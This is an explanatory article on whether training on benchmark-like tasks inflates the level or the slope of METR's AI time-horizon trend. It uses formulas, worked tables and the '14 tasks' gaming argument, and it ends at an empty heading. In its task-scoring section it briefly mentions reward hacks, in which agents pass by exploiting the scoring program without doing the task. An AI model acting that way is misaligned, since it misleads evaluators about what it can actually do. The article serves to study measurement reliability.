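# Does training towards benchmarks shift the level or the slope of AI capability trends?

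## Time horizons, trend lines and training on benchmark-like tasks

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Researchers track progress by comparing the scores of successive models, but a benchmark usually stops being useful for this after a few years, because models come to solve nearly all the tasks. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a measure designed to last longer, called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

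METR plots these horizons against the models' release dates, and the points rise along a steep, fairly straight line. Forecasters extend that line to estimate when AI agents (models that use tools and work through a task in many steps) will handle days or weeks of work on their own. But AI companies also train their models on practice tasks that can closely resemble benchmark tasks. A model may then do better on a benchmark than on equally hard work it wasn't trained for. Forecasts depend heavily on whether this advantage raises the whole line by a fixed amount or makes it climb faster than the ability it is supposed to track.

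### From timed tasks to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, built the first version from 170 tasks. Of these, 97 were software tasks from HCAST that take people between a minute and 30 hours, and seven were eight-hour machine learning engineering problems from RE-Bench. The other 66 were new, each a single step that takes 1 to 30 seconds. One of the shortest tasks is to pick out which of four files is a shell script, and one of the longest is to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster.

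In munge_data, for instance, a task from the middle of the range, the agent gets example files that show data in one format and then in another. It has to work out the conversion rules and write a Python script that applies them.

METR first measures how long a task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finished in 28, 56 and 112 minutes (invented figures), the ordinary average would be about 65 minutes, while the geometric mean, the cube root of the three times multiplied together, would be 56. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, explained on the AI risk research podcast AXRP (*David Rein on METR Time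 Horizons*) that some people take far longer than others, and METR did not want them to dominate the estimate. METR's actual rating for munge_data is 56 minutes. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, the researchers had no human times and used their own estimates.

Kwa and colleagues then ran each agent about eight times on each task. METR's current practice is six runs, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new measurements. A program scores every run as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, the pass mark represents human performance. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for reward hacks, in which an agent passes by exploiting the scoring program without doing the task.

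If an agent passes munge_data in five runs out of eight, that result is one data point. Across the whole suite, success rates fall as the time humans need rises, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated 50% time horizon of 56 minutes on the first task suite, with an uncertainty range of 28 to 94 minutes. It is a coincidence that munge_data is also rated at 56 minutes.

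Tasks that take people the same amount of time differ a lot in how hard they are for a model, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't necessarily pass munge_data in half its attempts. According to METR, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

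A time horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can keep working, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The figure applies only to the kind of work it was measured on. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision, partly because the models perceive screens poorly. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

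### Level, slope and doubling time

Finally, to show the trend, METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same height. The distance from one minute to two is the same as from one hour to two. Horizons that double at regular intervals therefore form a straight line. Kwa and colleagues measured a horizon of two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11 to 12 doublings in roughly six years.

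The level of a straight trend line is its height at a given date, and its slope is how fast it rises, in doublings per month. The doubling time, which is how long the time horizon takes to double, is the inverse of the slope, so a doubling time of six months means a slope of one sixth of a doubling per month.

The level and slope of a trend in time horizons can change independently. For example, if four imaginary models are released six months apart, adding 1 to the base-2 logarithm of each one's horizon doubles every horizon but leaves the slope of the logarithmic trend line unchanged.

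| Release (month) | Horizon (minutes) | log2 of horizon | After adding 1 | New horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 | 5 | 32 |
| 6 | 32 | 5 | 6 | 64 |
| 12 | 64 | 6 | 7 | 128 |
| 18 | 128 | 7 | 8 | 256 |

Adding c to the base-2 logarithm of the horizon multiplies the horizon by 2 to the power of c, so adding 1 doubles it and adding 2 quadruples it. The two sets of models differ in level but have the same slope, one doubling every six months. Their lines are parallel on the logarithmic plot, although the difference between them in minutes grows from 16 to 128, which can look like faster growth.

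Many measurement errors change the level of a trend but not its slope. If METR's suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, which raises the trend line without making it steeper. Kwa and colleagues therefore had more confidence in the slope than in the horizon of any single model. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a later reanalysis, supports their view. A systematic error in the human completion times can move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

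The slope is protected only from errors that affect early and late models alike. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the time-horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time for models released since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, though the set of models tested changed little. Anything that favours newer models over older ones makes the trend steeper, and training towards benchmarks could well do so.

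Doublings of the time horizon do not always represent equal amounts of progress, even though they are evenly spaced on the plot. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

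### Training environments and the forms of targeting

A language model first learns from a very large amount of text. Developers then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes whatever led to high scores more likely. Agents practice in training environments, each of which has a task, a workspace and an automatic grader. For example, the task might be to fix a bug in a folder of code, using a command line, and the grader might be a set of tests that pass once the bug is gone. The grader has to be automatic because there are far too many attempts for people to grade.

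METR's tasks are built in much the same way. They are self-contained, with precise instructions and outcomes that a program can check. With its files and its scorer, munge_data could serve as a training environment almost unaltered. This similarity can arise without anyone gaming the benchmark, since evaluators and developers both need easy, objective scoring and both find it in programming. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, notes that the laboratories have explicitly targeted programming and mathematics, and that these are natural targets for reinforcement learning because answers are easy to verify automatically. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to become clear. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the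 example of choosing a new research direction.

Rein said on the podcast that METR measures models on software tasks partly because AI developers concentrate on software, and acknowledged the legitimate objection that this overstates what models can do elsewhere. Rein argued that if the training methods are general, developers should find it fairly easy to apply them to other work later, but said it is an open question how far that holds.

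Targeted training means training on tasks chosen or built to resemble a benchmark, whether or not the benchmark's own tasks are used. The resemblance can be loose or close, and it is closest when benchmark tasks themselves leak into the training data. A model trained on munge_data itself could recall the conversion rules instead of inferring them from the examples. METR keeps some of its tasks private to prevent this, and when it tests open-source models, it looks for a hosting company that retains none of the data. Other benchmarks are more exposed to leaks. SWE-bench Verified, a standard software engineering benchmark, takes its tasks from large open-source projects such as matplotlib and django, so anyone who gathers public code for training may also gather the solutions.

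Lookalike tasks are a step further from the benchmark. A developer could generate thousands of file-conversion puzzles, each with its own hidden rules and none identical to munge_data. A model that practises on them learns a real skill, inferring rules from examples. It may also learn things that help only in this format, such as which details the hidden tests usually check or when a script is good enough to pass.

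The far end is broad practice in the same domain, such as debugging, data analysis and writing all kinds of programs, without aiming at a particular benchmark. This training is only loosely "targeted", and most of the skills the model gains are presumably ones its users want. But METR's suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, so practice in those fields raises the score more than equal effort on, say, legal drafting.

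Transfer is the part of a training gain that carries over to tasks unlike those trained on. It should increase as developers train on tasks further from the benchmark's own. For example, a memorised answer to munge_data is almost useless elsewhere, while skill at debugging helps a great deal with other tasks.

### The targeting gap

Two quantities need separate names. The measured horizon is the time horizon that a benchmark reports. The underlying horizon is the one that the same model would show on comparable tasks that nobody had trained towards. The targeting gap is the difference between them, counted in doublings:

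$$\log_2(\text{measured horizon}) = \log_2(\text{underlying horizon}) + \text{targeting gap}$$

Suppose a model's measured horizon on a benchmark is four hours. With a gap of 0, its underlying horizon is also four hours. With a gap of 1, the measured horizon is twice the underlying one, so the underlying horizon is two hours. With a gap of 2, it is one hour. A gap of 0.5 means that the measured horizon is about 1.4 times the underlying one.

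The underlying horizon is defined on "comparable" tasks, meaning tasks of the same sort as the benchmark's, equally long and cleanly specified, but unfamiliar from training. The difference between a model's software horizon and its coffee-making horizon reflects different kinds of work, so it isn't evidence about the gap.

The gap also doesn't measure how much targeted training a developer has done. Training that transfers completely raises both horizons equally, so only gains limited to benchmark-like tasks widen the gap. A company could spend most of its budget on benchmark-like environments and still have a gap near zero if the skills carry over to tasks its engineers didn't anticipate.

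If every model on the plot has the same gap, every point is too high by the same distance, as in the table above, and the slope is correct. If the gap widens from one generation of models to the next, each new point is further above its proper place than the last, and the measured slope is too steep. For example, a constant gap of three doublings makes every horizon eight times too long but doesn't change the doubling time, while a gap that grows from zero to one doubling over two years makes the measured doubling time too short.

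### The trend and its faster stretch

For models released between 2019 and early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days. They already suspected that the pace had changed, since o3 lay well above the long-run trend line. Using its enlarged task suite of January 2026, METR found a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. METR's next update was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). According to Newsroom America, it added tasks that take people far longer, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

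Shortening the doubling time from 207 days to 89 raises the slope from 0.15 doublings per month to 0.34. At the older rate a time horizon grows about 3.4-fold in a year, and at the newer one about 17-fold. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests are not identical. The January suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the original had 14. But the original suite gave a doubling time of 109 days for models released since 2024, so the change in task mix explains only part of the difference.

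The faster stretch began as developers were scaling up reinforcement learning on agent tasks. Kwa and colleagues had listed "agency training", or training models to act as agents, among the things likely to speed up the trend. In an August 2025 LessWrong post, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The post describes large scale-ups of reinforcement learning over that period, with progress somewhat faster than before but no very large jumps.

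The trend line steepened while models were getting much more practice on automatically graded tasks, the kind that make up METR's suite. This could have happened because agents became better at long tasks, or because the targeting gap widened with every generation. A single rise in the gap, spread over a few releases, would also steepen the line for a while.

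## How targeted training raises a measured time horizon

Suppose a developer adds several thousand training environments before its next release, mostly machine learning problems and cybersecurity puzzles, and the new model solves more of METR's tasks as a result. METR plots the task length at which its fitted curve crosses a 50% success rate, not the number of tasks solved, so the rise in the measured time horizon depends on the shape of the curve as well as on how much the model learned.

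### The success curve

In March 2026 METR published a note on its statistical choices that includes the formula for the curve:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a skilled person, and the logarithms are natural. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, large positive numbers come close to 100%, and large negative ones come close to 0%. METR estimates h and β from each model's results. The 50% time horizon is h, because the number inside σ is zero when t equals h. The steepness β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On tasks twice as long as its horizon, a model succeeds 20% of the time if β is 2 and 41% of the time if β is 0.5.

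The number inside σ is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, p/(1 − p). A model that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, so its log-odds are ln 4, about 1.39. Training gains are easier to describe in log-odds than in percentage points, because adding a fixed number of points would push some success rates past 100%. A gain of 0.4 in log-odds raises a success rate from 20% to 27%, from 50% to 60%, or from 80% to 86%.

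### Converting a gain into doublings

Say that practice raises the model's log-odds by the same amount, Δ, on tasks of every length. The new log-odds are

$$\beta(\log h - \log t) + \Delta = \beta\Big(\big(\log h + \tfrac{\Delta}{\beta}\big) - \log t\Big)$$

This is the old curve with log h replaced by log h + Δ/β, so the horizon grows by a constant factor:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h \cdot e^{\Delta/\beta}, \qquad \text{gain in doublings} = \frac{\Delta}{\beta \ln 2}$$

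To use this, we need β, which we can calculate from the ratio of a model's 50% and 80% horizons. At 80% success the log-odds are log 4, so the 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) times as long as the 80% horizon. If it is 5 times as long, then β = log 4 / log 5, or about 0.86. A log-odds gain of 0.4 then multiplies the horizon by e^(0.4/0.86), about 1.6, which is 0.67 doublings. A model that would have had a two-hour horizon instead has one of 3 hours and 11 minutes.

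A ratio of 5 between the 50% and 80% horizons is realistic. METR's figures for GPT-5 are 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, a running thread on the online forum LessWrong). The ratio is much larger for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizons are 12 hours and about 70 minutes, based on METR's March figures.

| Curve | 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon | β | Horizon after a gain of 0.4 | Doublings gained |
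|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep (invented) | 2 | 2 | × 1.2 | 0.29 |
| Worked example | 5 | 0.86 | × 1.6 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 | 5.5 | 0.81 | × 1.6 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 0.59 | × 2.0 | 0.97 |

The same amount of learning nearly doubles Claude Opus 4.6's measured time horizon, because its curve is flatter. If curves kept flattening with each generation, a fixed training gain would produce larger and larger jumps on the plot.

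Part of that flatness comes from the fitting method. The logistic curve implies near-certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them, and one such failure strongly pulls the fit towards a shallower curve. To measure this effect, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. The improved record gave a *shorter* 50% horizon, 9 hours instead of 12, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially. Claude Opus 4.6 was closest to the top of the suite, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so little data constrained the right-hand side of its curve.

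METR also tried giving every model the same β, and this version predicted results on unseen tasks better than the standard one. With a shared β, a gain of 0.4 adds the same number of doublings to every model's time horizon.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the data with a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and concluded that METR's horizons at 80% success are about ten times too long. A β computed from the ratio of two horizons therefore depends a lot on the statistical model used to estimate them, and 0.67 doublings is a rough estimate of the effect of a gain of 0.4.

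### Which tasks improve

So far the gain has been uniform, but training on chosen topics is bound to help some tasks more than others.

A gain on every task raises the horizon less if the model already always passes or always fails most of them. GPT-5 always passes about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always fails another third. Raising its log-odds of success by 0.4 on every task in this group barely changes the results on those two thirds. It raises the success rate on the remaining third from about 50% to 60%, so the average over the whole group rises from 50% to 53%. The log-odds of that average rise by 0.13, and this is the Δ in the formula. The horizon is therefore multiplied by about 1.2, instead of the 1.6 that a Δ of 0.4 would give.

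Models generally pass a given task on every run or fail it on every run. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated runs by one model at one task all ended the same way, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the fitted curve were right and the runs were independent. Small improvements in general skill will often leave the result on a given task unchanged, but supplying a skill the model lacked can turn a task it always failed into one it always passes. A developer who knows what a benchmark's tasks are about is well placed to find such skills.

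The length of the improved tasks matters too. METR's curve has only two adjustable parameters, so a change in one part of the curve shifts the rest. METR pointed out in its January note that better performance on tasks a model passes 20% of the time can lower its 80% horizon. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope (β) of 0.86 has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. If practice on day-long tasks lengthened its 50% horizon to 3 hours 12 minutes and lowered β to 0.6 (both invented figures), its 80% horizon would fall to 19 minutes, even though the model had not got worse at any task.

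Targeted training could therefore look strong or weak depending on whether one looks at the 50% or the 80% horizon. Practice on long tasks will tend to raise the 50% horizon most. Practice that removes careless failures on easy tasks mainly raises the 80% horizon, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it would have lowered the 50% horizon.

### The fourteen tasks

The best-known argument that training for a small number of tasks could raise a measured time horizon is *How to game the METR plot*, published by the LessWrong user shash42 in December 2025. The best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and by shash42's count only 14 of METR's tasks fell in that range. The topics were also public, because HCAST has a published description of every task, sorted by estimated length. Most tasks in that range are machine learning engineering problems or capture-the-flag challenges, in which the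 player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text.

A developer who wanted a longer horizon could generate practice tasks on those topics or buy them from a data vendor. shash42 didn't accuse anyone of doing this to improve a METR score, and thought the companies probably had other reasons to train on these topics. OpenAI had openly said it was targeting them for its Codex coding models. shash42 worried that METR measures exactly what the companies are working on, so its results are unlikely to generalise.

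A single topic can shift a model's measured time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, but its horizon was just under an hour because it failed every task between two and four hours. There were six tasks in that range, most of them capture-the-flag cybersecurity challenges. shash42 suspected that Anthropic had avoided training on cybersecurity because the skill can be misused. If so, training on it would have given the model a longer measured horizon.

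As a commenter under the post observed, when task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the share of tasks a model solves roughly equals the share that are shorter than its horizon. Solving one more task therefore raises the horizon by about one place in the list of tasks ordered by length. There are fourteen tasks between one and four hours, or seven per doubling, so when the horizon is in that range, each additional solved task lengthens it by about 10%. The 0.67 doublings in the worked example correspond to about five tasks. The effect of any one task can be larger or smaller because METR's actual fit gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones and adjusts β at the same time.

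shash42 also suspected that the logistic curve produced the exponential trend almost by itself. Using only each model's overall accuracy, with β fixed at 0.7, shash42 could recover the same straight line on the logarithmic plot. A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, refitted the data with a different curve and still got an exponential trend, though with huge error bars for some models. The employee thought the trend had other causes. METR's task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate, and models find the longer tasks consistently harder. shash42 largely accepted this, and came to see the overlap between METR's topics and the companies' priorities as the riskier problem.

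None of METR's replies resolves the problem of that overlap. One of the original paper's authors disagreed with some of the post but put the limited number and distribution of tasks near the top of a list of reasons people overrate the time horizon. That author's fuller answer became the January note, in which METR accepted that the suite lacked tasks of two hours or more for testing future models. This shortage matters for noise as well as targeting. With so few tasks, a model can gain or lose half a doubling by luck, so a real targeting effect of that size would be hard to see.

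METR's larger task suite only partly reduced the uncertainty. The upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate, but METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other times are estimates. Later models again became too capable for the suite to measure precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and a 1.6-fold gain from targeted training would be undetectable within that twelvefold range. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

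The wide intervals apply to single models, while a trend line is fitted to many. shash42's argument is relevant to the growth rate only if training on METR's topics intensified. That is plausible for 2025, but counting tasks can't establish it.

### Ability and horizon

The conversion from Δ to doublings relies on difficulty rising steadily with the logarithm of human time. In their October 2026 reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI models, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes.

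Their method comes from item response theory, the statistics behind standardised school tests. They give each AI model an ability, α, and each task a difficulty, θ:

$$\text{log-odds of success} = \alpha - \beta\theta$$

The steepness β is the same for every AI model. A task's difficulty is a function f of human time, plus adjustments for the task's family and for the task itself. The shape of f is fitted to the data and can bend, but it can never slope downwards. METR's standard curve corresponds to a straight-line f, except that METR gives each model its own β. In Nguyen and Fithian's version, a model's 50% horizon is the human time at which f reaches α/β.

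They fitted this to part of the data and tested it on task families they had left out. It beat the straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two versions nearly coincide for the strongest models.

A hypothetical example shows how much a flat stretch in f matters. Suppose difficulty rises by one unit with each doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only a tenth of a unit per doubling. Three models then get the same boost in ability, enough to handle half a unit more difficulty.

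| Horizon before | Horizon after | Doublings gained |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 42 seconds | 0.5 |
| 2 minutes | 32 minutes | 4 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour 25 minutes | 0.5 |

All three learned the same amount, but the middle one gained eight times as many doublings. If targeted training gave every generation the same boost, the boost would seem to grow as models entered the flat stretch and shrink as they left it. Someone estimating the growth rate from these horizons would see progress accelerate and then slow down, even though the effort spent targeting the benchmark hadn't changed.

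METR's published plot seems less affected by this than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates to the plot's units and found them almost identical to METR's horizons, closer than their refitted horizons were. Because METR forces a straight line through the flat stretch, its horizons behave more like a measure of ability than of human time. A constant boost in ability should therefore produce a roughly constant lift on METR's plot, whereas the lift would vary on a plot of the refitted horizons.

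The best models passed the flat stretch by early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a time horizon of about an hour, so that stretch can't explain later changes in the trend. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may flatten or steepen again on tasks longer than those in the 228-task suite. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026 extend into that range, so equal gains in ability may again produce unequal jumps in measured time horizon.

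In other kinds of work, human completion time can predict AI success even less well. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer use, 76% of the tasks that take a person more than two hours were hard for AI agents, but so were 44% of those that take less than half an hour, often because the agents struggled to read and operate the screen. When human time predicts success this weakly, β is low, so a small gain in log-odds produces a very large gain in horizon.

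### The part that transfers

Back to the developer with its several thousand new environments. Its model gained Δ on METR's tasks, and the remaining issue is how much of that gain would show up on comparable tasks that nobody had trained towards. The gain divides into two parts:

$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{transfer}} + \Delta_{\text{local}}$$

Only the transferring part, which is real capability, also lengthens the underlying horizon. If there was no targeting gap before the training and β is the same for both sets of tasks, then

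$$\text{underlying horizon} = h\,e^{\Delta_{\text{transfer}}/\beta}, \qquad \text{targeting gap} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{local}}}{\beta \ln 2}$$

For a model that started at two hours and gained 0.4, with β at 0.86, the possible outcomes look like this.

| Share of the gain that transfers | Measured horizon | Underlying horizon | Targeting gap (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 h 11 min | 3 h 11 min | 0 |
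| 60% | 3 h 11 min | 2 h 39 min | 0.27 |
| 0% | 3 h 11 min | 2 h | 0.67 |

A single round of practice usually teaches a model both general skills and habits specific to the test. A model trained on thousands of capture-the-flag challenges learns to read unfamiliar code and try different attacks in turn, which should help with any security work. It also learns to expect exactly one planted weakness that can be found in a few hours. That habit is useless or even harmful on a real network, which may have no weakness at all.

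Evaluators can try to write tasks that reward only skills that carry over. But METR noted in January that to keep gradable tasks from overestimating performance on real work, evaluators have to build more realistic settings than AI companies build for their own training, which is hard.

A gain can also transfer fully to unfamiliar programming tasks and still be of little use elsewhere. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. Newsroom America describes two tests of judgment in the November 2026 update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results matter for what agents can do in a job, but, like the coffee-making figure, they compare different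 kinds of work and so aren't evidence about the targeting gap.

Users' impressions are a poor guide to the targeting gap for a similar reason. Under shash42's post, one commenter doubted that the best models had become three times as capable over 2025, as their horizons suggested. Someone involved in building the benchmark replied that unrepresentative tasks might be part of the explanation, but that a doubled horizon shouldn't feel like doubled capability anyway. When an assistant's horizon doubles, you step in half as often, but each time you have about twice as much code to look through and the failures are more complicated. On tasks much longer than the horizon, they suggested, a doubling might speed up the work by only about 1.2 times. So a model with no targeting gap could easily disappoint people who expected its usefulness to grow as fast as its horizon.

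METR's curve alone can't distinguish the rows of the table, because the measured horizon is 3 hours 11 minutes in every row. Telling them apart requires a second set of tasks that the developer hadn't trained towards, which is why people have looked closely at METR's comparison of its public and private tasks.

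## The one-time boost: a higher line with the same growth rate

A targeting gap affects the trend's growth rate only if the gap changes from one model to the next. In the simplest case, it opens once and then stays the same.

Let t be a model's release date in months, D the underlying doubling time, and u₀ the base-2 logarithm of the underlying horizon at t = 0. Suppose that from month T onwards every model gets targeted training that gives it a gap of B doublings. Measured horizons then follow

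$$\log_2(\text{measured horizon}) = \begin{cases} u_0 + t/D & \text{if } t < T \\ u_0 + t/D + B & \text{if } t \ge T \end{cases}$$

Both lines contain the term t/D, so both rise by 1/D doublings a month, and the later line is B doublings higher. If D is 7 and B is 1, every model released after month T has twice the horizon it would otherwise have had, and horizons still double every seven months.

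The boost can also be measured in time. The line rises by one doubling every D months, so a boost of B doublings puts each model where the old line would have been B × D months later, which is seven months in the example. People who argue for a one-time boost often state its size in months or years, and dividing that time by D gives the boost in doublings.

Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a limited resource or a novel situation. Models did worse on messier tasks than on clean ones of the same length, but the two trends were roughly parallel, as success rates on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. A constant targeting gap would produce the same pattern, with the benchmark on the higher line and unfamiliar tasks on the lower one.

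METR's plot would look the same if the training transferred completely and the gap stayed at zero. Most people who read the recent acceleration as a one-time boost have this case in mind, and think agents really improved through a change that can't be repeated.

### Why a boost might happen only once

A developer can go from no reinforcement learning on agent tasks to some of it only once, and the early gains may be the easiest. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 version from late 2023 and 32 by o1, which OpenAI released a year later. In 12 of the GPT-4 failures the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed, and only 2 of the o1 failures were of that kind. Earlier models also struggled with basic tools. GPT-4o, for instance, sometimes wrote a Python script by issuing a separate command for every line. Once a model reliably writes the whole file in one go, more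 training on that point gains nothing. (These habits help with almost any agent task, so losing them should raise the underlying horizon too.)

A boost can also end when the share of compute used for reinforcement learning stops rising. Suppose a developer's total training compute quadruples every year, and the share used for reinforcement learning is 1%, 10%, 50% and 50% in four successive years (invented figures). Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 40-fold, 20-fold and finally fourfold, the same rate as the total. If horizons respond to reinforcement learning compute, they rise unusually fast for two years and then slow down.

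The boost is temporary if the targeted tasks stop at a fixed length. Suppose a developer trains a model to pass nearly every task in METR's suite up to four hours long, while its underlying horizon is two hours. Its measured horizon is four hours, so the gap is one doubling. If the developer adds no environments for longer tasks and the underlying horizon doubles every seven months, it reaches four hours after seven months. The measured horizon is still four hours, so the gap has closed. To keep the gap at one doubling, the developer has to supply environments for longer and longer tasks as its models improve. If the length of those tasks grows faster than the underlying horizon, the gap widens with each generation and the measured slope is too steep.

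### How one step passes for faster growth

The lines before and after a step are parallel, but METR and others usually fit a single line through all the models in some period. The boosted models come later in that period, so the fitted line is steeper than either of the parallel lines.

The size of the tilt follows from the formula for a least-squares line, whose slope is the covariance of date and log-horizon divided by the variance of the dates. If models come out at even intervals over W months, the variance of the dates is W²/12. If the step of B doublings comes a fraction f of the way through, its covariance with the date is B·W·f(1−f)/2. Dividing one by the other gives

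$$\text{fitted slope} = \frac{1}{D} + \frac{6\,B\,f(1-f)}{W}$$

Suppose the underlying doubling time is seven months and a step of one doubling occurs halfway through a 24-month period. The true slope is 1/7, or 0.143 doublings a month. The step adds 6 × 1 × 0.25 / 24, or 0.0625, so the fitted slope is 0.205 and the fitted doubling time is about 4.9 months. The fitted figure alone doesn't show that horizons doubled every seven months both before and after the step.

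The distortion is largest, for a period of a given length, when the step falls in the middle, and it vanishes when the step falls at either end. It also fades as data accumulate. If the first model came out at month 0 and the step happened at month 12, someone refitting the line over the years would get these results:

| Months of data | Fitted doubling time (months) |
|---|---|
| 12 | 7.0 |
| 15 | 4.8 |
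| 18 | 4.6 |
| 24 | 4.9 |
| 36 | 5.6 |
| 48 | 6.0 |
| 60 | 6.3 |

Growth looks fastest about six months after the step, when people are most likely to be writing about a new trend, and the apparent rate takes years to return to the true one. Dropping old data removes the distortion completely only if you drop every model from before the step. If the step lies more than a third of the way through the period, dropping just the first few models makes the distortion worse.

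A single jump would be visible on the plot, but it would blur if several developers adopted the same training at different times. Suppose four companies take turns releasing models, and each gains one doubling when it adopts the training, at months 6, 9, 12 and 15. The average gap above the old trend then grows by a quarter of a doubling every three months. For about a year, the doubling time falls from seven months to 4.4 (0.226 doublings a month instead of 0.143), and then it returns to seven.

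METR fits its trend only to models that set a new record on release. Once one company has adopted the training, rivals that haven't will mostly stop setting records, so the step is less blurred. Some blurring remains if the first adopter started behind the leader. If it was half a doubling behind and the training adds one doubling, its model beats the record by only half a doubling, and the rest of the step appears when the leader adopts the training too.

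### One step and METR's three doubling times

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the release that introduced the larger task suite, gives three doubling times for three starting dates. Growth is faster for later starting dates, a pattern that looks like steady acceleration but that one large step up in level would produce almost as well.

Suppose horizons had always doubled every 7.6 months, except that in early 2025 they jumped eightfold, by three doublings. With models spaced evenly up to late November 2025, the formula gives:

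| Models released since | METR's doubling time (days) | With one eightfold step (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| 2023 | 131 | 121 |
| 2024 | 89 | 88 |

The size of the step and the 7.6 months were chosen to match the top and bottom rows, so only the middle row tests the single-step explanation. The real releases also weren't evenly spaced, since METR had only three models from before 2023. Still, the three figures alone can't rule out a single step, and a trend that really sped up in 2024 would produce similar figures.

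The horizons of individual models are more informative. On the larger suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and o3, released in April, had a horizon of 121 minutes. The horizon doubled in under two months. At the old pace it would have risen by about a quarter of a doubling, so o3 was about three quarters of a doubling ahead of schedule. That is the largest jump among the 2025 models that METR measured on the larger suite, and it is far short of three doublings. If a boost is the only explanation, it must therefore have been spread over many releases between 2024 and late 2025. While such a boost lasts, the trend looks the same as if the gap were growing with every generation, and the two differ only in what happens afterwards. Statistical tests for a break in the trend have the same problem.

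### The case for a one-time boost

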